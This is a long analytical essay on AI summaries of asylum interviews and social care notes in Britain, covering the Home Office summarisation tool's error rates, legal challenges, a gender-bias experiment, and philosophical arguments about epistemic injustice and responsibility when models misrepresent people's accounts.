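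### How a lost phrase can lead to a refusal

Suppose a woman tells an asylum interviewer that police held her for three days because of her ethnic group, and the AI summary leaves out the reason. Refugee law protects people who fear persecution for certain reasons, including race, religion and political opinion, so a caseworker who relies on the summary may treat the detention as ordinary policing and refuse her claim. Claude made a similar change in the Cambridge study when it replaced "ableism" with "discrimination", but none of those students was waiting for a decision.

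How often this happens depends on the officials as well as the summaries:

share of cases decided wrongly because of a summary = share of summaries with an important error × share of those errors that officials miss × share of missed errors that change the decision

If 10% of summaries had an important error, officials missed one in five of these errors, and one in four of the missed errors changed the decision, the summaries would cause a wrong decision in 0.5% of cases. These numbers are invented too. The British evidence gives a rough idea of how many summaries are faulty, but hardly any idea of how many faults officials miss. Errors can also work in a claimant's favour, and people whose claims fail can appeal.

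### The Home Office pilot

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense it into a short document for the caseworker who decides the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), two offices tried the tool in 2024, in two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, and a comparison group of 15 worked without it in each phase. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

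By caseworkers' own reports, reviewing transcripts took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less with the tool. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it.

In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot's other results therefore come from caseworkers who saw only summaries that the specialists had approved.

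Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure appears to come from the same survey, in which case it represents six people. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, and the Home Office left out their replies.

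Reviewers rated the quality of a sample of decisions. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse, but a pilot of this size could only have detected a large effect. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups, assuming about half of the decisions passed.

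The Home Office also checked whether the tool affected some claimants more than others. Among claimants of the most common nationality, it found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups of caseworkers, but it acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

The summaries had no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search for the passage behind it. The designers left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers told the evaluators that this searching was why the tool saved them little time.

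### The tool in daily use

Alex Norris (2026), then the minister for asylum, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that the tool became operational on 27 April 2026. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group also dates the rollout to all asylum caseworkers to April. The group says the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

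Home Office specialists have since checked a sample of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network reports the results in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Sam Illingworth explains the marking criteria in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), a blog post that draws on the department's replies to information requests.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Daily use, April to July 2026 |
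|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review |

Summaries that failed the first review, or that a reviewer flagged, went to specialists for a second. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries and failed 30, which is 15% of the original 203. Illingworth reports 139 passes and 45 failures in the first review, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for.

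Both 22% and 15% are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is rough. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true share of failures at the second review could be from about 10% to 20%, so chance could account for nearly all of the gap between 15% and 9%. The two checks also used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to fail a summary. Reviewers in 2026 considered whether a summary left out the most important facts from the interview as part of a relevance score, but a low score could not fail the summary. The newer figures may therefore undercount omissions, the type of error that would have hurt the woman in the invented example.

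Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage relies on an estimate of 70,000 Home Office cases in those four months, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a rough failure rate, whatever the total. The more serious problem is that nobody screens the other summaries as the specialists did in the pilot, so caseworkers can now receive the kind of summary the specialists would have removed.

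Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox. Illingworth found that the inbox received seven reports in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures in just 203 summaries. Caseworkers may be missing the faults, or they may notice them and not report them.

### Is it lawful?

In March 2026, before the rollout, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that it had commissioned. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) concludes that the Home Office risks breaching several existing duties:

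- Caseworkers must consider all the material facts. If a summary leaves one out and the caseworker relies on it, the decision may be irrational in law. If the summary contains a false statement, the decision may rest on an error of fact.
- Many claimants say they face torture, so Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous examination of their claims. The lawyers doubt that an examination is rigorous enough if it relies on error-prone summaries without proper safeguards.
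- Before it uses such a tool, a department must find out enough about its accuracy, its bias and the alternatives.
- Fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI and to show them the summary. The lawyers think its failure to tell them is probably unlawful.

The lawyers also criticise the pilot's test of decision quality, arguing that the Home Office should have measured whether the summaries picked out the material facts. They cite research showing that models can neglect the middle of a long text and struggle with what a narrator only implies. Both weaknesses could matter in a 50-page interview with someone who finds it hard to speak directly about what happened.

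This is advice to a campaign group, not a court judgment, and it relies on what was public before the rollout. The Home Office disputes parts of the criticism. Norris told Parliament in April that the department had carried out equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. But it has not published the equality assessment, and Open Rights Group reports that it released the data protection assessments only in redacted form. In June the ICO, the information regulator, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department was entitled to withhold material about the evaluation of its asylum AI pilots.

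Norris said that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that the arrival of AI had not changed this. Illingworth points out that, as a result, claimants never see the summary of their interview, although they may correct the record of it. The woman in the example could not tell the caseworker that the summary had left out her ethnic group.

There is also a dispute about the government's own AI guidance, the AI Playbook. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles. The department's explanation referred to the pilots, which ended before the Playbook was published in February 2025, so it would not excuse the rollout 14 months later.

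The Home Office was still using the tool in late 2026. In October, Open Rights Group called on it to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but would not confirm whether AI was among them. The Home Office replied that the tools do not make decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations.

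### AI notes in social care

Social workers in many British councils now use AI tools to record and transcribe conversations and draft case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, counted 85 local authorities that use such tools in social care. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026), the institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities (Government Technology, *AI transcription in social work saving time*), along with senior staff who had bought or evaluated the tools. The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care.

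Almost all the social workers told the institute that the tools had real benefits, including saving time. The institute's Imogen Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by a Christian charity, mentions serious errors in official records, which wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Such a note stays on a person's file, where it could influence a later decision, for example about whether a parent can look after a child. An interview study can establish that errors like this occur, but not how often.

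Social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write, but some of those interviewed spent about two minutes checking it and others up to an hour. A social worker who was in the room can compare the notes with their own memory of the conversation, which is an advantage over an official who knows a person only from documents. Still, two minutes is very little time to compare a draft with a long conversation. The institute says the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented" in official records, a phrase the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes.

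Councils' evaluations have focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. The institute interviewed staff, so its research can't show how those people feel about having a tool write up their conversations. In the asylum system, objections come mainly from campaigners. Caterina Rodelli of the rights group Access Now told The Star (*AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, 2025) that using AI to summarise applicants' interviews is highly dehumanising, given how much trauma people have to relive in them. She was arguing on claimants' behalf, and a survey of claimants might find a wider range of views.

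### The same care notes with a different gender

The best evidence that AI summaries can distort care records comes from an experiment at the London School of Economics. Sam Rickman took real case notes about 617 people receiving adult social care and made a second version of each person's notes, changing only their gender. Several models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Because the two versions describe the same health problems, a consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model.

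LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in its summaries about men. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the notes were about a woman, it described her as independent despite her limitations and able to look after her personal care.

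A reader who saw only one of those summaries might judge it accurate. But councils allocate care according to need, and the person in the second summary seems to need less of it. The experiment measured only wording. It does not show that any woman received less care or that any council uses Gemma for this purpose. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference between men and women, so the choice of model matters, and a council could test for the problem before buying a tool.

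Rickman's method would also work for race, but case notes may contain other clues to a person's background, such as a name, a language or a place of worship, and a researcher would have to decide which of them to change.

### Do officials catch the errors?

The main defence of both kinds of tool is that a trained person remains responsible. Norris told Parliament that asylum caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. If caseworkers read carefully, they should find the ethnic group missing from the summary when they reach the transcript, and the faulty summary will do little damage.

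The lawyers who advised Open Rights Group doubt that a summary can save caseworkers time if they read everything anyway, so they suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries instead. The pilot's figures only partly support this suspicion. Caseworkers with the tool still spent about 49 minutes on a transcript, so they were not just reading the summary. The pilot did not record whether they read the whole transcript faster because they knew what to expect or skipped parts of it.

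Some caseworkers can also rely on their own memory of the interview. In a 2025 survey by the borders inspector, 73% said they always or often used an "interview-decide" approach, in which the person who interviews the claimant also decides the claim. For them, the summary may mainly refresh that memory.

Caseworkers must read the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen point out that the Home Office does not require them to check the summary against it. A caseworker who starts with the summary may also read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind. In some situations, people tend to trust computer output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the pilot thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people often can't tell what has influenced them. A better test would be to put known errors into some summaries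 and count how many caseworkers notice.

Caseworkers do this reading in poor conditions. John Tuckett (2026), the borders inspector, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 84% of the caseworkers surveyed thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of work, while 2% thought they prioritised quality. He calculated that in the year to October 2025 only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months.

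The technical specialists who check caseworkers' work were struggling too. When senior staff reviewed the specialists' work on decisions, they found only 38% of it satisfactory. Technical specialists also approved the summaries in the pilot, so they may have missed some faulty ones. Tuckett's inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the rules did not allow Copilot for either. Some staff may likewise not follow an instruction to read all the evidence.

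The inspection ended in December 2025, before all caseworkers had the summarisation tool, so its findings are about the workplace, not the tool's effects. The AI tool whose reliability "varied", according to news reports of the inspector's findings, is a separate one that searches country policy documents.

Tuckett's findings can also support the case for the tool. Caseworkers were making many poor decisions without AI summaries, partly because they failed to explore important facts. A good summary could help an inexperienced caseworker find those facts in 50 pages of transcript. Delay also harms people, and about 58,500 cases were waiting for a first decision in October 2025. If the tool led to faster decisions of the same quality, many claimants would benefit.

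So far there is little sign that AI summaries have sped up Home Office decisions. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed officials down. But they do mean that multiplying the 23 minutes saved in the pilot by the number of cases isn't a reliable way to estimate the benefit.

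It is also unclear who would benefit from the time saved. Parker hopes that social workers will spend it with the people they support. Home Office managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, so caseworkers might have to use any saved time to decide more claims rather than look at each one more carefully.

### Did anyone measure differences by race?

None of these evaluations reports whether summaries were less accurate or led to worse outcomes for people of a particular race. The Home Office pilot compared outcomes for one nationality. The published results from the 2026 checks are not broken down by group. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed staff but did not score summaries, and the London School of Economics experiment changed only gender.

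The 2026 checks were too small to compare groups. If people of one nationality made up a tenth of the 203 cases, only about 20 summaries would be theirs. At the average failure rate, four or five of those would fail, so one or two failures more or fewer would look like a large difference between groups.

Huijzer and Chen's test of GPT-4o is the closest evidence on the asylum tool's model, and its results are mildly reassuring. But the test used short, invented requests, which are very different from an asylum interview, where someone describes persecution through an interpreter and the transcript can run to 50 pages.

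Measuring differences by race in real cases would require the Home Office to record claimants' characteristics consistently. The inspector recommended in 2023 that it routinely collect data on vulnerability and protected characteristics, which include race. The department had not done so when Tuckett's inspection ended. It had extended its own deadline to 31 March 2026, four weeks before the summarisation tool became operational.

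## Who is harmed or wronged when a model frames someone's account?

If an asylum summary leaves out why police detained a woman and her claim fails as a result, she is clearly harmed. It is harder to say who is harmed when a model's summary attributes a "hatred for white people" to the Black American who had had few good encounters with them. Subbiah and colleagues used that summary as an example of misrepresentation, so no psychological finding depends on it. But suppose a psychologist had relied on it, counted the interviewee as hostile to white people and published the result. The interviewee, other Black Americans, the psychologist, the psychologist's readers and people who give interviews in future could each have a complaint, and each complaint would need different premises.

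### The speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, notes that listeners have to judge quickly whom to believe and use stereotypes to do it. Some stereotypes are reliable enough for this. But when a stereotype contains a prejudice against the speaker, the listener gives the speaker too little credibility and may miss out on knowledge. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, a form of epistemic injustice, which is a wrong done to someone as a knower.

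Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, recounts one of Fricker's main examples, from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial for assaulting a white woman, says he visited her because he felt sorry for her. The white jurors cannot imagine a Black man pitying a white person, so they decide he is lying and convict him. The interviewee's case is similar in that both speakers talk about their dealings with white people, and a feeling that fits a stereotype replaces what they said.

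But the jurors heard Robinson and disbelieved him, whereas someone who reads only the summary never sees the interviewee's words. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe forms of epistemic injustice as gaps between an ideal and what actually happens. Two of their formulas, put into words, bring out the difference:

credibility deficit = |speaker's reliability − credibility the listener gives the speaker|

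uptake deficit = |what the speaker could contribute − what the audience takes up|

When a model's framing attributes to an interviewee a hatred they never expressed, a reader may believe it because they trust the interviewee completely. The credibility deficit is zero, so by this measure there is no testimonial injustice. The uptake deficit is large, because the reader learns almost nothing of what the interviewee said. Nobody has a scale for either deficit in an interview, and Quaresmini and colleagues accept that such measures capture only part of the wrong.

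The uptake formula represents what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial quieting. This happens when an audience "fails to identify a speaker as a knower", according to a definition quoted in The Feminist Wire. The interviewee knew how Black and white people met, or failed to meet, where they grew up. The summary presents that knowledge as a symptom of the interviewee's attitude.

According to Maitra, Fricker thinks that one of the main harms of testimonial injustice is that listeners treat the speaker as a mere source of information. Life-story research always uses what people say as evidence about them, and interviewees know this, but a good analysis also keeps what the person was saying about the world. This summary keeps only an attitude that it wrongly attributes to the person.

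Hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's other main form of epistemic injustice, concerns the concepts people have for making sense of their lives. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who experienced it struggled to explain what was wrong. Society lacked the concept because women had too little part in shaping shared ideas. The interviewee does not seem to have lacked any concept, so the failure was in how the account was interpreted.

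*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model misportrays or erases marginalised people because it lacks the cultural context to interpret them. The paper's example is a set of Midjourney images of a time traveller taking group selfies, including one in which Spanish conquistadors and Aztec warriors smile side by side. A summary that presents a history of racial separation as one person's hatred misses context in a similar way.

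Still, one summary cannot show what caused the error. The model may have repeated a stereotype of Black hostility from its training text, which Kay and colleagues would call "amplified testimonial injustice". They also cite the philosopher José Medina's distinction between leaving people unseen and giving a false picture of them. The interviewee's summary gave a false picture of them, while the woman whose childhood abuse was missing from her summary was left unseen, at least in the part of her life she had described at length.

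### The group

Psychologists interview individuals partly to learn about groups, so readers of the imagined study would form a false belief about Black Americans. This could harm other Black people more than the interviewee. Because researchers hide interviewees' names, a reader can't hold the supposed hatred against the interviewee but can hold it against other Black people they meet.

Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others treat as speaking for a group, although neither they nor the group accepts that role. Others may keep treating them this way even when they protest. Someone who describes their own life to a psychologist hasn't offered to speak for Black Americans, but readers may treat them as if they had. If the summary of their account is faulty, they become a spokesperson for a view they never expressed, and they can't protest if they haven't seen the summary.

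The psychologist also speaks for the interviewee. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether scholars may ever legitimately speak for people who are unlike them or less privileged. Some feminists reject the practice as arrogant. But scholarship that aims to free people from oppression seems to require it, because scholars who keep silent leave the discussion to others.

A psychologist who writes about Black Americans' lives faces Alcoff's dilemma whether or not they use a model, but using one adds a problem of accountability. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, argue that systems like ChatGPT cannot hold "a single, describable point-of-view" and so lack something accountability requires. A positionality portrait doesn't give interviewees anyone to hold to account either.

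*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes a slower and larger loss, "generative hermeneutical erasure". It happens when people rely on models trained mostly on Western text, and the models' concepts displace local ways of making sense of life. The Akan people of Ghana, for example, call what gives life to the body *okra*. When Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" in July 2025, none of the answers used Akan concepts. ChatGPT can define *okra*, but it doesn't use the concept in explanations unless prompted.

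Mollema developed the idea for non-Western ways of knowing, so applying it to a Black American speaking English to an American psychologist requires an argument. Kay and colleagues point to a possible source for one in the work of Patricia Hill Collins, who described a form of knowledge that Black women gain from their own experience and pass on through relationships and community. If Black Americans have their own ways of understanding segregation and racism, a model could push those aside too. To the objection that dominant and marginalised groups share most of their concepts, such as what an empty fuel gauge means, Mollema replies that the concepts lost are the ones they don't share.

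Even so, generative hermeneutical ignorance fits this case better than erasure, which describes it poorly because one false sentence does not displace a way of thinking. To show erasure, researchers would need evidence, which does not exist, that models regularly turn accounts of segregation into accounts of personal feeling and that people then begin to lose the ability to talk about it as segregation.

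Fricker's theory about whose knowledge counts has faced a related complaint. Kay and colleagues cite critics who argue that she did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas earlier.

### Readers and researchers

Readers of the imagined study would believe something false and would have little chance of noticing. Mollema argues that people need some ground for doubt before they can reasonably doubt a model, and that getting correct answers to ordinary questions gives them reason to trust it. Kay and colleagues describe a "credibility excess", in which people believe an algorithm over the person or group it misrepresents. Readers who have only the summary don't have the person's own account to weigh against it.

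However, an honest mistake that misleads readers wrongs them only if somebody owed them care. That is easy to defend for published research, because researchers present their findings as the result of careful reading. Readers have a stronger complaint if the paper doesn't mention that a model did the reading.

The psychologist could also be harmed, by a retraction or by losing interviewees' trust. But they chose the tool and could have checked the summary against the transcript, so they are more plausibly responsible for the damage than a victim of it. They might still have a complaint against a company that sold them the tool. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* notes that makers of interview-analysis software now offer AI features ranging from summaries to full automation, often at extra cost, although studies have not shown that models can describe the experiences of minority communities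 well.

### People who may say less in future

Dotson also describes testimonial smothering, in which speakers cut their testimony down to what they think their audience can understand. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (Warman, 2021) uses the idea to help explain why patients do not tell clinicians about abuse at home. Warman gives three conditions for smothering: a misunderstanding would probably have serious consequences, the audience has already shown it cannot handle such testimony, and a harmful kind of ignorance explains this failure.

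People interviewed for a psychology study only partly meet these conditions. A misunderstanding rarely has serious consequences for them, and they can't know that a model has failed with similar accounts unless someone tells them. An asylum seeker has far more to lose. If asylum seekers learned that summaries tend to drop certain details, some might leave out whatever they expected the software to get wrong, even if it would help their claim.

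None of these works measures whether people say less when they know that a model will read their words. The effect would be hard to detect because a transcript doesn't record what someone decided not to say. Kay and colleagues expect that people who feel misrepresented will also stop trusting institutions whose advice could help them, for example on health. This prediction is reasonable but hasn't been confirmed.

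### Can a model commit testimonial injustice?

McWilliams notes in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that, for Fricker, testimonial injustice involves both a moral fault and a fault in reasoning. The prejudiced person typically resists counter-evidence because of a morally bad emotional investment in the prejudice. Llama 3 presumably has no emotional investments. If so, it cannot commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, even if its summaries often repeat a stereotype.

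Fricker's account of power offers a possible reply. A traffic warden has power over drivers because she can fine them. But power can also work through a whole society without anyone exercising it, as when members of a group do not vote because everyone, including them, sees the group as uninterested in politics. Stereotypes can influence people who do not believe them. Perhaps this kind of power can also work through a model trained on a society's writing, even if the model has no prejudice of its own.

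That reply relies on Fricker's view that power can work without an agent, but it leaves out her requirement for testimonial injustice. Maitra points out that, in Fricker's account, the prejudice must belong to an individual listener. Maitra doubts that Fricker should require this. Without the requirement, the charge against the model is easier to make, but it no longer implies that anyone is to blame.

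Mollema defines epistemic injustice as anything that involves wronging someone as a knower, and does not mention prejudice. On this view, AI systems can play a part in an injustice because they have a limited, artificial kind of agency, even though they lack intentions. The definition covers models, but it doesn't explain what makes a misreading a wrong rather than just a mistake.

*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that all interpretation begins from "prejudices", meaning the assumptions and experience that an interpreter brings to a text. A model has prejudices in this sense, since its training text shapes how it reads. But Gadamer thought that nobody can understand anything without them, so having them is not a fault, whereas prejudice in Fricker's sense always is. Lockwood's argument therefore shows that a model's reading is never neutral,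 but it does not show that the reading is unjust.

The prejudice is simpler to look for in a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that Fricker treats judgements of credibility as a kind of perception, which stereotypes can distort. A psychologist who reads "hatred for white people" in a Black interviewee's summary may miss the error because it fits their existing picture of Black people. If the same psychologist would have checked the transcript before accepting "hatred for Black people" in a white interviewee's summary, their prejudice contributed to the oversight. Researchers could test this by planting matching errors in summaries of Black and white interviewees.

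### Can an unseen summary wrong someone?

Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating a claim they have on others. An act often does both, but it can do one without the other. For example, someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and never mentions it wrongs the friend, even if the friend's life goes on exactly as before.

For Chien and Danks, harm requires a change in thoughts or feelings, so by their definition a summary that the interviewee never sees does not harm them. A pseudonym also protects the interviewee's reputation. Quaresmini and colleagues draw on earlier philosophical work to argue that someone can be wronged as a knower even if they suffer no later social or economic loss. Their argument applies to the interviewee only if the interviewee had a claim to a fair reading.

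Maitra thinks that a prejudiced judgement about someone does not always wrong them. Maitra imagines Zara, who skips an article because its author identifies himself as a supporter of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Zara knows little about the movement and the author is trustworthy, so her judgement is prejudiced and mistaken. Yet Maitra thinks Zara does the author no injustice, because she does not owe every stranger on the internet a fair hearing. Jurors do owe witnesses a fair hearing, because they accepted that duty when they agreed to serve.

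A researcher is more like the juror than like Zara. The researcher asked the interviewee to talk about their life, perhaps for hours, and offered to study what they said, which plausibly creates a duty to represent the interviewee fairly. Maitra also suggests that the jurors' duty may instead come from how much Robinson has at stake. By that standard, an official owes more to an asylum claimant than a psychologist owes to an anonymous interviewee.

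Maitra adds that jurors who stop listening to Robinson out of sheer laziness wrong him too. Similarly, a psychologist who publishes a model's summary without checking it can wrong the interviewee even if neither the psychologist nor the model is prejudiced. The same applies to refusals. When a model skips much of what a man said about being shot and the researchers do not go back to it, they have failed to listen to him, even though nobody has said anything false about him.

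This is also why Subbiah and colleagues did not wrong the interviewee in the same way. The wrong lies in relying on an unchecked summary, but they had the model produce the summary to look for errors, and they corrected the false impression when they described it.

### Human interpreters also distort

Human analysts also choose what to include and bring their own biases, as the life-story and firearm studies both acknowledge. So the fair comparison for a model is with the people who would otherwise do the work, under the same deadlines and with whatever checks they would use, not with a perfect reader.

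The firearm study had substantial checks on its human coding. The coders used member check-ins to review the accuracy of their first codes, and the lead researcher reviewed the final ones. A tired student coding a hundred transcripts alone would set a much lower standard for a model to meet. Neither of the two interview studies measured how often human analysts misrepresent Black interviewees, so the models' errors can't be compared with a human error rate.

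Judging the harm requires knowing the direction of the errors as well as their number. In an invented example, human analysts misjudge 10 of 100 Black interviewees, making five seem more hostile than they are and five less hostile. A model misjudges only six, but makes all six seem more hostile. The model misrepresents fewer individuals but does more to create a false picture of the group, so someone could prefer either, depending on whether they care more about fairness to each speaker or about avoiding stereotypes.

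Kay and colleagues argue that people can overcome gaps in understanding through conversation, education and cultural exchange, whereas a model's gaps come from the limits of the technology. This may overstate the contrast, since developers can retrain a model. Researchers can also run a model on the same interview many times with one detail changed, which they can't do with a human reader who remembers the first version.

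Speakers may care about more than accuracy. Someone who describes a brother's death to an interviewer may want another person to take it in, and even a flawless machine summary would not meet that wish. How much this matters depends on what interviewees want, and some might prefer that fewer people read about the worst days of their lives.

### If nobody else would read the interviews

Defenders of models can argue that an imperfect summary is better than none. Survivors of firearm violence gave their time so that researchers could learn how to prevent it. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* points out that slow coding delays publication and research-based violence prevention. If a team has no money for human coders, leaving the interviews unanalysed also fails the men who gave them.

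The strength of this argument depends on the number of interviews. Human coding in the firearm study took about an hour and 40 minutes per interview, and even a poor research group could probably find that much time. But at the same rate, 1,000 interviews would take nearly 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work, and without a model they might go unread.

A summary can still be worse than nothing, because everyone can see when an interview hasn't been read, but the "hatred" summary is a falsehood that looks like a finding. The risk is smaller if the researcher uses the model only to find passages worth reading, because a person then sees the original words before drawing any conclusion. But the researcher would still not read the passages that the model skips.

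Beltoft and Galke want computer scientists to build transparent, reproducible and private tools for interpretive research, so that researchers don't have to choose between general-purpose chatbots and no AI at all. Such tools would be more useful to future projects than to a team that has to decide this year what to do with its transcripts.

The argument also has a moral gap, because better violence prevention may benefit survivors as a group without making up for a false statement about one of them. The interviewee might accept the risk for the sake of the research, as volunteers for medical trials do. Consent is important because that decision is the interviewee's to make.

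### What did the interviewees agree to?

Consent is separate from accuracy. A model could summarise an account perfectly and still do something the speaker never agreed to. And someone who agrees to machine analysis has not agreed to let researchers publish falsehoods about them.

Both sets of interviews were complete years before the models that processed them were released in 2024. When the interviewees agreed to take part, they had no reason to expect that a program would write a fluent interpretation of their lives. If researchers may use an account only in ways the speaker agreed to, and nobody can agree to a use they cannot foresee, then both teams should have asked for consent again.

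This argument is too broad, because it would also require fresh consent whenever a team bought new software for organising transcripts. Research participants usually agree to a purpose and to limits on who will see their words, and they leave the choice of tools to the researchers. A better test is whether the new tool changes something that would have mattered to them when they decided to take part.

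Most people would care who receives their words. Beltoft and Galke warn that text sent to commercial AI systems could end up in training data, and that companies often process it in countries with different privacy rules. Both teams avoided these risks by running the models on secure machines, so an interviewee who was promised confidentiality has little reason to complain about who received their words.

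Even on secure machines, a model is still interpreting people's accounts. The men in the firearm study could form an opinion of the anthropologist who interviewed them and decide how much to tell him. They probably assumed that he or people he had trained would interpret what they said. They may never have made that a condition of talking to him, but if some would have spoken less openly had they expected a model to do it, using one matters to their consent.

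People joined the life-story study to help psychologists understand adult lives, but computer scientists later used their interviews to test software. This change of purpose may depart further from what participants agreed to than the use of a model does. However, the tests exposed errors that could have misrepresented the same people in later research.

In describing its interviews, neither team says whether the interviewees agreed to machine analysis. The Maryland team reports that an ethics board approved the interviews and that the men were volunteers paid $50 per interview. Subbiah and colleagues report that they had an agreement on how they could use the data, and ethics approval for the part of their work in which students rated summaries. The original consent forms may be worded broadly enough to cover new methods of analysis.

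If they do not, researchers may be able to ask again. The lead researcher in the firearm study kept a password-protected list linking the men's names to their pseudonyms. But after more than ten years, some of the men would be hard to find, and an unexpected call about the day they were shot could distress them. The life-story participants, who came back for yearly interviews, may be easier to reach.

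On this reasoning, the original consent most plausibly covers private tests meant to find a model's errors. It is less likely to cover a study that publishes a model's interpretations without anyone having read the interviews, and least likely to cover one that sends the transcripts to an outside company. It cannot cover everyone affected. One interviewee talked about a brother's death and another about a father's murder, and their relatives never signed anything. One Black interviewee also cannot consent on behalf of all Black Americans to a false picture of them.

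### Who is responsible?

Saying that a model misrepresented someone doesn't settle who should answer for it. Each of the main candidates controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | Premise for holding it responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training text, safety training and claims about what the model can do | It could foresee this use and this kind of error. |
| Researcher | Choice of model, instructions and checks against the transcript | Inviting someone to tell their story creates a duty to represent them fairly. |
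| Institution | Ethics rules, funding and workload | Those who set the conditions share responsibility for their predictable results. |

Meta and Alibaba released the models in the life-story study for general use. The companies could foresee that people would use the models to summarise interviews, but they could not check each summary. Their responsibility grows once they know of a recurring fault. Kay and colleagues warn of "willful hermeneutical ignorance", where people with power over a technology keep misunderstanding marginalised people's experiences even after those people have explained them. A company that sells a tool specifically for analysing interviews has a weaker excuse from the start, because it invited this use.

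The researcher is most directly responsible, because only the researcher has a relationship with the interviewee and only the researcher can check the phrase "hatred for white people" against the transcript before anyone else reads it. This holds even if the model caused the error, just as a professor answers for a false quotation that an assistant put in the professor's book.

Beltoft and Galke blame missing infrastructure, not bad ethics, when fellow researchers rely on ChatGPT and then list its use among their study's limitations. Researchers do not choose the conditions they work in, and missing infrastructure explains why they use a poor tool. It may reduce their blame, but it does not force them to publish what the tool produces. Universities and funders share the responsibility when they expect more interviews than a team has time to read, and so does an ethics board that approves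 such a project without asking who will check the summaries.

In government these roles overlap. The Home Office chooses the summarisation tool, sets the targets and employs the caseworkers who read the summaries. It also decides the claims, so it has both the researcher's duty to the speaker and the institution's control over working conditions. Social workers are in a harder position, because they take full responsibility for notes from a tool their council chose. If the council leaves them too little time to check the notes, it should share the blame for the errors they miss.

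## Should qualitative researchers refuse to use these models?

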